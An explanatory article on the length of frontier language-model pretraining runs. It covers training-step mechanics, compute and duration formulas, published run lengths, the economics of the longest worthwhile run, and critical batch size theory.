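# How long frontier AI pretraining runs take, and what limits how fast they can be done

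## What a pretraining run consists of and how its length is calculated

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train such a model in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes trillions of words of text and code, and the training software adjusts it after each portion to improve its predictions. A pretraining run for the largest models lasts weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processors (TPUs) are the best known.

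A run's wall-clock duration is the calendar time from its start to its end, including pauses. Developers can shorten it by adding accelerators, up to a limit that depends on how training is divided into steps and what must happen within each step before the next can begin.

### One training step

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, reports an average of about 3.9 characters of English per token. The model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that multiply the values passing through the network. Training changes only these numbers. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers.

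*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on GPU clusters, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers in order, and at every position the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The software compares these predictions with the actual next tokens in the text to calculate the error. In the backward pass, it works through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower that error. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Finally, the optimiser, or update rule, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats with the next batch.

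The batch size is the number of tokens in one step. The playbook gives a usual range of 4 to 60 million tokens for recent models. Most of Llama 3 405B's run used batches of 16 million tokens, or 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. All the sequences in a batch are processed with the same parameter values, so different accelerators can work on them at the same time and then add up their gradients.

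Consecutive steps must run one after another, because the gradient for the second batch has to be calculated from the parameter values that the first update produces. A developer could calculate the gradients of both batches from the old values, but that would amount to one step with a batch twice as large. Within each step, a layer also cannot start on a token until the layer below has finished with it. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) build a theoretical model of how large a run can fit into a fixed period, and they trace the hardest limits to these two sequential dependencies, between batches and between layers.

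### How much arithmetic a run needs

The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that it takes. A simple rule gives it to within about ten percent for ordinary cases:

*total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to process one token in training. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as much computation, 4 FLOP. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that this is because each weight matrix requires two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient of the weights, and the other gives the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs to continue the backward pass. *Language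 Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same count.

For Llama 3 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta states the same figure.

The rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its sequence. That computation grows with sequence length. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, in a model about 8,000 numbers wide, it equals all the other computation only at around 64,000 tokens. The omission is modest for Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens. A full count in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a 2025 speed test of the same model, is about 9% above the rule's estimate.

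Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. Each of their layers contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the calculation counts only the active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh of Llama 3 405B's total, even though the model has more parameters and was trained on about 50% more data.

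### From arithmetic to days

Dividing the arithmetic by the speed of the hardware gives the time. EleutherAI's *transformer math* writes this as compute equals throughput times time, where throughput is the number of GPUs times the speed each one actually achieves. With an allowance for time that goes to waste, it becomes what can be called the compute formula:

*duration = total FLOP ÷ (accelerators × achieved FLOP per second) + lost time*

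Lost time is time spent on restarts, pauses and repeated work. Achieved speed is always well below the speed on the chip's data sheet, since accelerators spend part of each step waiting for data or for one another. The ratio of achieved speed to data-sheet speed is called utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOP each token requires, divided by the peak FLOP per second. The numerator includes only arithmetic that the model strictly requires. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them in the backward pass, and MFU excludes this extra work.

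Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At that scale, each GPU performed 400 trillion FLOP per second (400 TFLOP/s), about 40% of the chip's peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers Meta used (its utilisation). Together the GPUs performed 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Dividing the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by that rate gives 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days of computing.

A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. On 576 H100s, NVIDIA measured 55% utilisation with 16-bit numbers and 44% with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit run was still faster, taking 62 days per trillion tokens rather than 98, because the chip's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

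The compute formula also shows that developers need clusters of thousands of chips for speed much more than for memory. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 44 days on 8,960 TPUs at 40% utilisation. About 225 TPUs would have enough memory, but the run would then take 1,752 days, or nearly five years.

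The number of accelerators is in the denominator of the formula, so doubling it halves the computing time only if the achieved speed per accelerator stays the same. Repeated doubling could shorten a run to an afternoon if that speed held at any number of accelerators, but the formula gives no reason to expect that it would.

### Counting steps instead

The same duration can be built up from steps, which gives the step formula:

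*duration = (tokens ÷ batch size) × time per step + lost time*

The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) likewise substitutes batch size times steps for tokens in the rule for total compute. The two duration formulas are therefore equivalent, but the step formula makes the serial part of the run explicit, since steps must happen one after another however much hardware is used.

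Meta raised the batch size while training Llama 3 405B, so the number of steps has to be added up across three batch sizes. The batch size started at 4 million tokens, doubled after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled again after 2.87 trillion. The times below assume 16,384 GPUs, each running at 400 TFLOP/s throughout.

| Part of the run | Batch size | Steps | Time per step | Computing time |
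|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 252 million tokens | 4 million | 63 | 1.5 s | under 2 minutes |
| Up to 2.87 trillion tokens | 8 million | 359,000 | 3.0 s | 12 days |
| Up to 15.6 trillion tokens | 16 million | 796,000 | 5.9 s | 55 days |
| Whole run | | about 1.15 million | | 67 days |

The 252 million tokens in the first row may be a misprint for 252 billion, since 63 steps is a very short time to use a smaller batch for stability. In that case the total would be 1.19 million steps, closer to the 1.2 million Meta scheduled, though the total is roughly a million either way.

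In a run of 1.15 million steps, one extra second per step would add 13 days. Finishing the run in a week would require each step to take about half a second.

A run can process more data in fewer steps if its batches are larger. By the playbook's figures, the first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took 350,000 steps. DeepSeek, a later Chinese model, was trained on ten times as much data in batches of about 60 million tokens, which took about 230,000 steps. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory that processed 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,000 steps, or 50 million tokens a step. It used half as much data as Llama 3 405B but took less than a seventh as many steps.

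Doubling the number of accelerators can halve the training time in two ways. The developer can double the batch size, which halves the number of steps. This halves the time if each step takes no longer and the model still learns as much from each token. Alternatively, the developer can keep the batch size the same, but then each step must take half as long.

NVIDIA's test increased the number of GPUs from 576 to 2,304 and the batch size from about 2 million to 8 million tokens, a fourfold increase in both. The time per step rose only from 17.5 to 17.7 seconds, so the projected time to train on a trillion tokens fell from 98 days to 25. That is almost perfect scaling, but the test ran for 50 steps on synthetic data. It measured how fast the GPUs processed tokens and could not show whether a model would learn as much from them in larger batches.

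Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens per step in configurations with 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs. Throughput fell from 430 TFLOP/s per GPU in the smaller configuration to 400 in the larger one. By the rule for total compute, doubling the GPUs therefore cuts the step time from 11.0 to 5.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.86 rather than the ideal 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop in throughput to each group of GPUs having fewer sequences to process per step, 16 instead of 32. A 7% drop for one doubling is small, but it may not stay that small after many more doublings.

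Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours in the model card for the 405B model, which is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, compared with the estimate of 67. If the 400 TFLOP/s includes the attention arithmetic that the rule omits, the computing takes 73 days. The other five days are about what one would expect, since Meta says the run spent over 90% of its elapsed time on useful training despite frequent interruptions. The close match may be partly coincidence, because the GPU-hours may include work outside the pretraining run, and any stretch on 8,192 GPUs would have made the calendar time longer than 78 days.

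### What the duration leaves out

Both formulas describe only the final run, which comes after plenty of other training. To choose the size of the 405B model, Meta first pretrained a series of small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated from the results. The largest of these experiments used 10²² FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the compute for the final run. Meta used other small models to choose the mix of data. Foreman recommends trying a range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, for a few hundred steps before committing a whole machine. In his group's trials of an 80-billion-parameter model, training broke down within the first dozen or so steps with several different optimisers. Such experiments can take a long time, but a developer with a working recipe does not need to repeat them.

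The end of a run is harder to define. Meta includes a late phase on longer texts, which used about 800 billion tokens, in pretraining, whereas Reflection lists a separate "midtraining" stage. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its small model took about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 GPUs, 20 hours on long texts, a week of mid-training on 64 GPUs and about ten days of post-training. The length of that run could fairly be given as 23 days, or as about 41 days if every stage is counted. Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and handle particular kinds of task, is a separate job with its own schedule. Beam's reinforcement learning, only one part of its post-training, took four weeks.

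Within a pretraining run, four things could stop a developer from gaining more speed by adding accelerators. First, above what is called the critical batch size, adding tokens to each step no longer reduces the number of steps nearly in proportion. Second, if the batch size stays fixed as accelerators are added, each one does a smaller part of the step and spends more of its time exchanging data with the others. Third, each step has to pass through every layer forwards and backwards, however many accelerators share the work, and each operation and message has a minimum delay. Fourth, larger clusters break down more often, and each failure can halt the whole run and send it back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

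## How long published runs have taken and why developers choose months

The largest language models with published or estimated training times took about three months to pretrain. Smaller ones have taken from three weeks to seven months.

The evidence for these figures is uneven. Some developers report the number of days, as the Allen Institute for AI does in *Olmo 3* (2025) and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center does in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Others publish GPU-hours and cluster size, from which the number of days can be calculated. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took 2.66 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, which comes to 54 days. For many closed models, there are only outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists training times for notable models up to July 2025 but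 does not mark which figures are estimates.

It also has no accelerator or token counts, which is why the table below has dashes. Run sizes not taken from the list are calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Run (year published) | Size (FLOP) | Accelerators | Tokens | Days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | — | — | 95 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | — | — | 180 | Epoch AI's list |
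| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | — | — | 100 | Epoch AI's list |
| ByteDance's MegaScale production run (2024) | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | — | — | 21 | Epoch AI's list |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | up to 16,384 H100s | 15.6 trillion | 78 or 89 | Computed from GPU-hours (78); Epoch AI's list (89) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s | 14.8 trillion | 54 | Computed from GPU-hours |
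| Grok 3 (2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | — | — | 90 | Epoch AI's list |
| Salamandra 7B (2025) | 6.0 × 10²³ | 512 H100s, at times 256 | 12.9 trillion | 49 | Stated by the developer |
| Salamandra 40B (2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 512 to 2,048 H100s | about 9 trillion | 215 | Developer's forecast during the run |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | — | — | 133 | Epoch AI's list |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 5.5 trillion | 44.5 | Stated by the developer |

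The two figures for Llama 3 405B may both be right, since the 78-day figure is calculated as if all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout. If the run used only half of them for about three weeks, the same number of GPU-hours would take 89 days.

OpenAI published no training time, chip count or token count for GPT-4, so the 95-day figure comes from outside the company. Epoch's list has no training time for any Claude model, any OpenAI language model after GPT-4, or any Gemini model after 1.0 Ultra.

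Olmo 3 is the best documented run in the table. It used 512 GPUs for the first 9.5 days and 1,024 for the next 35. With all 1,024 from the start, the same GPU-hours would have taken 40 days. Averaged over the elapsed time, each GPU did about 300 TFLOP/s of useful work, three quarters of the speed Meta reported for Llama 3. Two further stages, on selected data and on long texts, brought the total to about 47 days. The developers had an evaluated reasoning model 56 days after training started.

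Salamandra 40B has the longest duration in the table, at an estimated 215 days of effective training time, which excludes time lost to hardware failures. At the speed per GPU that Meta achieved, 2,048 H100s would do the arithmetic for this model in about a month. But the team trained on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer it shares with other researchers, and had to switch between 2,048 and 512 GPUs depending on what was free. Once the machine had opened to other users, every new job also had to queue until enough of the machine was available.

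In 2026, developers of several large open models published enough detail to calculate how much computing their training runs used. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the one in *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, comes to 1.0 × 10²⁴. Like Beam, these are mixture-of-experts models, and each needed between an eighteenth and a thirty-eighth of Llama 3 405B's arithmetic. On Meta's cluster, at the speed Meta achieved, the computing for each would take two to four days, compared with 67 days for Llama 3. Sparse models usually use chips less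 efficiently, so a real run would take longer than that, but the difference from Llama 3 is very large.

In July 2026, Kimi launched K3, a much larger open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The launch post gives no token count, chip count or training time, and leaves training details to a later technical report.

### More chips have gone into bigger models

Runs of about the same size have taken very different lengths of time. Falcon-180B and the ByteDance run each needed a little under 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Falcon-180B took 180 days and the ByteDance run took 21, so ByteDance's cluster must have been almost nine times as fast on average. DeepSeek-V3 and EXAONE 4.0 were slightly smaller and took 54 and 133 days, respectively. Even if some of these figures are rough estimates, errors are unlikely to account for a ninefold difference. The difference reflects how much hardware each developer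 had and was willing to commit to the run.

By contrast, the six models in Epoch's list that used 10²⁵ FLOP or more all took between 89 and 104 days to train, even though the largest run used 32 times as much compute as the smallest. The six are GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B in nearly the same time. Its developer, xAI, had a much faster cluster and used it to train a bigger model, although it could presumably have trained one of Llama's size in a fraction of the time.

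Some of this agreement may come from how the figures were estimated. Figures like 90 and 100 days are suspiciously round, and anyone estimating an undisclosed training time is likely to start from what is typical. Nemotron-4 340B took 92 days and Llama 3.1 took 78 or 89, which suggests that runs of about three months were common in 2024. Training times for the closed models may have varied more than the estimates do.

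### Durations grew until 2023 and then levelled off

Epoch AI also estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate they double roughly every two years. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of training time against publication date. It covers the 38 models for which Epoch had a training time and that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Training times for notable models of every kind, going back to 2010, grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 a year.

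The early part of the trend appears in individual models. GPT-3 took 15 days in Epoch's list, DeepMind's Gopher (2021) took 38, Google's PaLM (2022) took 64, and GPT-4 took 95. The growth did not continue after that. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90 days, whereas a frontier model released that month would have taken about 180 if durations had kept rising by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4's 95 days.

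Extending the same trend to December 2026 gives about eleven months. The newest runs with published durations were much shorter. The Olmo 3 run took 44.5 days, and the pretraining of EngGPT2, the small 2026 model whose stages the previous section listed, took 23 days. Both models are far from the frontier, so they are poor evidence about what the leading laboratories do. The six largest runs are better evidence, and they suggest that durations levelled off at about three months from 2023 to early 2025. The 1.4 figure is a fair summary of the whole period since 2020, but it seems a poor guide to the length of the next run.

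Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in compute per training run since 2018 to longer training. If durations have stopped rising, that third has to come from more or faster chips, as it did between GPT-4 and Grok 3, when compute per run rose about seventeenfold while the duration fell slightly.

Epoch expected run lengths to stop growing for economic reasons. Its median estimate was that they would reach the longest duration worth choosing in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The argument behind that estimate is also the most developed explanation of how long a run should last.

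### The longest run worth starting

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time to train, but starting later means better chips for the same money and better training methods. A very long run will therefore produce a worse model than a competitor's run that starts later and finishes on the same day.

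Call the deadline *T* and the start *S*, so that the run lasts *L* = *T* − *S*. Let *g* be the rate at which progress makes a dollar of hardware more productive. The useful compute that the developer has accumulated by the deadline is

*useful compute = constant × e^(gS) × (T − S)*

"Useful" includes improvements in method. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, it triples the useful compute.

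Suppose the developer now puts off the start by one day. The chips and methods improve by a fraction *g* (measured per day), and the run loses one day out of *L*, a fraction 1/*L*. Waiting pays as long as *g* is larger than 1/*L*, which is to say as long as the run would still be longer than 1/*g*. Once the run is down to that length, further waiting costs more than it gains. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the same answer:

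*best length = 1 ÷ g*

The calculated best length for a training run depends only on the speed of progress, and gets shorter as progress gets faster. It doesn't depend on the deadline, the budget or the current price of chips.

Epoch later estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. The formula uses continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these factors: ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30. They add up to *g* = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

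The formula also shows how much is lost by choosing a different length. The figures below use the same rates and assume the same budget in every row.

| Length of run | Useful compute by the deadline, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 46% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 1 month | 28% |
| 1 week | 7% |

A developer loses only about 6% by training for six or twelve months instead of the optimal length. A three-month run, the usual length for the largest models, loses a third, which the developer could make up by buying 50% more chips. Cutting the run from three months to one week would take roughly nine times as many chips, even if training sped up in proportion to the number of chips.

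Epoch puts a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months around its estimate. The main unknown is algorithmic progress, which it places between twofold and sixfold a year. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, twofold algorithmic progress gives a best length of 12 months and sixfold gives a little under 6. Kimi estimates that K3 converts compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. If the whole field improved at that rate, the best length would be about ten months, but this is one developer's figure for its own models and may not apply to others.

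### How the answer depends on what improves

The 2022 analysis used slower rates of progress, and its answer depended on which kinds of progress it included. With hardware alone, whose price-performance was then doubling every 2.46 years, *g* was 0.28 and the optimal run length was 3.6 years. Including algorithmic progress shortened that to 1.2 years. The rate for algorithms came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Sevilla and colleagues already suspected that this rate was too low for language models.

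Spending on the largest runs was growing faster than hardware or algorithms were improving. It rose about 2.8 times a year (a continuous growth rate of 1.03), so a developer who waited a year could spend a larger budget. The longest run worth doing was 9.1 months when hardware and budget growth were counted, and 6.5 months when algorithmic progress was included too.

Budget growth is a reason to wait only if the developer has to buy every chip at the start. A developer who can save the state of a run and resume it on a larger cluster can start now and add chips as money comes in. In a small example, Olmo 3's developers doubled the number of GPUs after 9.5 days. When developers can add chips this way, budget growth no longer affects the best run length, which goes back to 3.6 years with hardware progress alone. Epoch left budget growth out of the 8.6-month estimate for this reason.

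Leaving out budget growth entirely may go too far. In May 2026 Epoch added a case to the 2022 analysis in which developers can add chips during a run but can't change the training method. Chips added later run an older method, so the faster the budget grows, the more a developer gains by waiting for a better method before starting. With the 2022 rates, the best length in this case is 10.2 months. With the newer rates for algorithms and hardware and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months, near the bottom of Epoch's range.

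Developers also sometimes change their method during a run. K2-Horizon's developers changed the data mix of their largest model after 7 of its 15 trillion tokens. They kept the weights, discarded the optimiser state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Motif 3's developers began with 19 datasets and had 57 by the end. Developers can therefore use better data in a run that has already started, but they usually can't change the architecture, because the trained weights fit only the network they were trained in. A run can usefully last longer if its developer can adopt more of its improvements midway.

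### Does anyone decide this way?

Past runs give little sign that developers time their training to get the most compute per dollar. Among 95 runs up to 2023 with a recorded duration and chip type, the average run used a GPU that was two and a half years behind the newest, so it got about half the performance per dollar that it could have had. In the model, developers who accept shorter runs get better hardware in return, but within any one year the shorter runs did not have better-value chips.

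Longer runs in the same data also got much more compute per dollar. This suggests that most developers could have gained by training for longer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison charges the full purchase price of the chips to a single run, which makes any longer run look cheaper per FLOP.

The model's assumption of smooth progress is also doubtful. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same hardware. Researchers associated with EleutherAI have said that they give little thought to delaying runs for better hardware, because jumps in hardware are hard to predict. Sevilla and colleagues accept that progress comes in steps, but expect this to shift the best run length only occasionally, and by only a few months.

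A more serious difficulty is that the formula gives the chips no value after the run, although their owner can use them for the next model, for experiments or for serving customers. Buying a large cluster shortly before the deadline is therefore much less wasteful than the formula implies. The argument for a long run nearly disappears for developers that rent chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that renters have a strong incentive to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on a much larger number of GPUs. If anyone could rent any number of chips for any length of time, and training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, the best run would be almost instantaneous.

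Sevilla and colleagues reply that the model gives an upper limit on run length, which can hold even if developers don't use the model to decide. Nearly every factor it leaves out shortens runs. A developer will stop before the limit if it wants to release early, rents its hardware, or worries about tying up its money. If it trains past the limit, a competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day will have a better model. The record is compatible with this. Only two runs in Epoch's list exceeded the 8.6-month limit, and both trained game-playing systems: OpenAI Five (296 days) and DreamerV3 (272 days). The longest language-model run listed is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days, and Salamandra's expected 215 days would also be under the limit.

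That compatibility is weak support, since any theory that predicts runs shorter than eight months would pass the same test. The claim about competitors also assumes they have similar budgets, but differences in the number of chips matter far more than differences in timing. Grok 3's run was nine times the size of Llama 3 405B's at about the same length, while the table above shows that tripling a run from three months to nine would gain only about 50%. The economic argument is good evidence that multi-year runs are a mistake, but it explains much less about why developers settle on three months.

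### Why three months and not three weeks

A simpler explanation fits the data better. A developer has a certain number of chips and decides how long it is willing to keep them on one training run. The resulting compute then determines the size of the model and the amount of data. Each extra week of training on a given cluster improves the model a little, but it also delays the release, which loses the developer attention and customers. Developers seem to choose the length of a run mostly by weighing these two effects. This would explain why xAI's much larger cluster led to a much larger run rather than a shorter one, provided that xAI stood to lose about as much from waiting as other developers did.

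The size of the cluster depends on money and access. Sirovatka and colleagues explain that training stability was a key concern in the design of Trinity Large because the project had limited time and compute. K2-Horizon's developers shared their machines with other work, under a scheduler that ranked jobs by priority. The Barcelona team used whatever part of its supercomputer was free. The durations of these runs therefore don't show how fast the models could have been trained.

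The cost of the computing itself gives developers little reason to prefer a long run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Olmo 3's developers assume, renting 1,024 H100s for 56 days costs $2.75 million. Renting eight times as many for one week would cost the same, provided that 8,192 GPUs were available and the work sped up eightfold. Suppliers would probably charge more for the shorter rental, because the GPUs might stand idle before and after it. A developer that owns its cluster would likewise have to find other work for the chips after a short run. It may also need new buildings and power connections for them, which it pays for whether the run lasts a week or a year.

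The months in the table reflect what developers chose with the hardware they had, so they give only an upper limit on the shortest possible duration. Comparing runs lowers that limit. If Epoch's figures are right, Grok 3's cluster averaged about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second over its 90 days. At that speed, the arithmetic for Llama 3 405B would take under ten days. With Llama's batch sizes, the run's 1.15 million steps would then have to average about 0.7 seconds each instead of about 5.

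## The critical batch size: how much data one step can use

One way to shorten a run is to take fewer steps, each with more tokens. This works only up to a point, because each extra token in a batch adds less information about how to change the parameters. Even a cluster large enough to process all of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens at once could not train the model in a single step.

### Why a larger batch needs fewer steps

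Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. The ideal update would follow the true gradient, calculated over all the text the model is meant to learn from. That would take a pass through the whole dataset for every step, so the software estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of samples. Each sample's gradient points partly in the true direction and partly in a direction specific to that sample, since a page of computer code and a recipe call for different changes to the weights. These differences partly cancel in the average, and the remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a batch four times as large has half the noise.

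When the batch is small, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Any two very large random batches give almost the same gradient, so processing both is hardly better than processing one.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Suppose an update moves the parameters by a step size ε along the estimated gradient. The expected change in loss is approximately

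*change in loss = −ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) ÷ B)*

Here *G* is the true gradient, *H* describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, Σ describes how much the gradients of single samples vary, and *B* is the batch size. The first term is the improvement from moving downhill. The second is a penalty for moving too far. Part of this penalty comes from the curvature along the true gradient and is there even without noise, while the rest comes from the noise and shrinks as the batch grows.

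Choosing the best step size for each batch size gives the gain from one step:

*dL = dLmax ÷ (1 + Bnoise ÷ B)*

*dLmax* is the gain from a step with no noise. *Bnoise*, the gradient noise scale, is tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG, the ratio of the penalty's two parts when the batch is one sample. A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the maximum gain, and doubling it raises this to 17%. A batch equal to the noise scale gives 50% of the maximum, and doubling it gives 67%. At ten times the noise scale, doubling the batch only raises the gain from 91% to 95%.

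The maximum exists because a gradient describes the slope only at the current parameters. More data in one step makes the estimate of that slope more precise, but a step that is too large will still overshoot, so extra data can't replace the steps that follow.

### Trading data for steps

The same formula shows how many steps a whole run needs. If each step makes only a fraction of the maximum progress, the run needs proportionally more steps. Let *S* be the number of steps and *E* the number of examples (for a language model, tokens) needed to reach a given loss. *Smin* is the number of steps with an infinite batch, and *Emin* is the amount of data with a very small one. If the noise scale stayed constant throughout training, then

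*S = Smin × (1 + Bnoise ÷ B)*

Multiplying by the batch size gives the data: *E = Emin × (1 + B ÷ Bnoise)*, where *Emin = Smin × Bnoise*. Eliminating the batch size from the two equations leaves the trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues proposed:

*(S ÷ Smin − 1) × (E ÷ Emin − 1) = 1*

The noise scale changes during training, so the critical batch size is defined from the measured curve, as *Emin ÷ Smin*. This value should be close to a suitable average of the noise scale over the run.

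| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Infinite | 1 | Infinite |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum amount of data, so even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of steps. The amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to the data. If a developer adds accelerators in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time, going from a fifth of the critical size to the critical size takes five times as many accelerators and makes the run three times as fast. Another fivefold increase speeds up the run by only a further factor of 1.67 and triples the arithmetic.

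The curve is smooth, so the critical size is a conventional point on it rather than a sharp threshold. Other researchers have chosen different points.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that many of the assumptions in their derivation are unfounded, and they rely on experiments to support the result. They trained image classifiers, game-playing agents and other networks at a range of batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach various levels of performance. Most of the results fitted the curve well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small image-compressing network to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the team version of the video game Dota. The only language model they tested was a small one of an older design.

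Later work on modern language models supports the large-batch end of the curve. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the curve fitted its measurements decently across model sizes and target losses. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) fitted the number of steps as a constant plus a term that falls with some power of the batch size. In the trade-off curve, that power is exactly 1, and the fitted values for five model sizes lay between 0.97 and 1.07.

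### The limit grows with the amount of data

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether bigger models can use bigger batches because of their size or because they are trained on more data. Developers usually increase both together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

They trained models with 85 million, 151 million, 302 million, 604 million and 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. For each size, they first did a baseline run with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step and about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. They then counted how many steps other batch sizes, from 64 to 16,384 sequences, needed to reach the baseline's final loss. Learning-rate schedules normally require fixing the length of a run in advance, so they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average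 of the weights instead.

They define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling from the baseline would give. This is much stricter than the definition used by McCandlish and colleagues, which allows 100% more data than the minimum. On the trade-off curve, the batch that uses 20% extra data is a fifth of McCandlish's critical size. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve puts the 20% limit at 1.3 million tokens and McCandlish's critical size at 5.7 million. Many apparent disagreements about the critical batch size come from comparing numbers based on different definitions.

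When Zhang and colleagues increased model size and data together, the 20% limit rose from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. They then separated the two:

- With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the limit grew as model size to the power 0.087. A model ten times as large could use a batch only about 22% larger.
- With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the data varied between 0.28 and 4 times the baseline, the limit grew as data to the power 0.47. Ten times as much data allowed a batch about three times as large.

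Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different learning-rate schedule and carefully tuned weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights). They used hundreds of training runs with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter.

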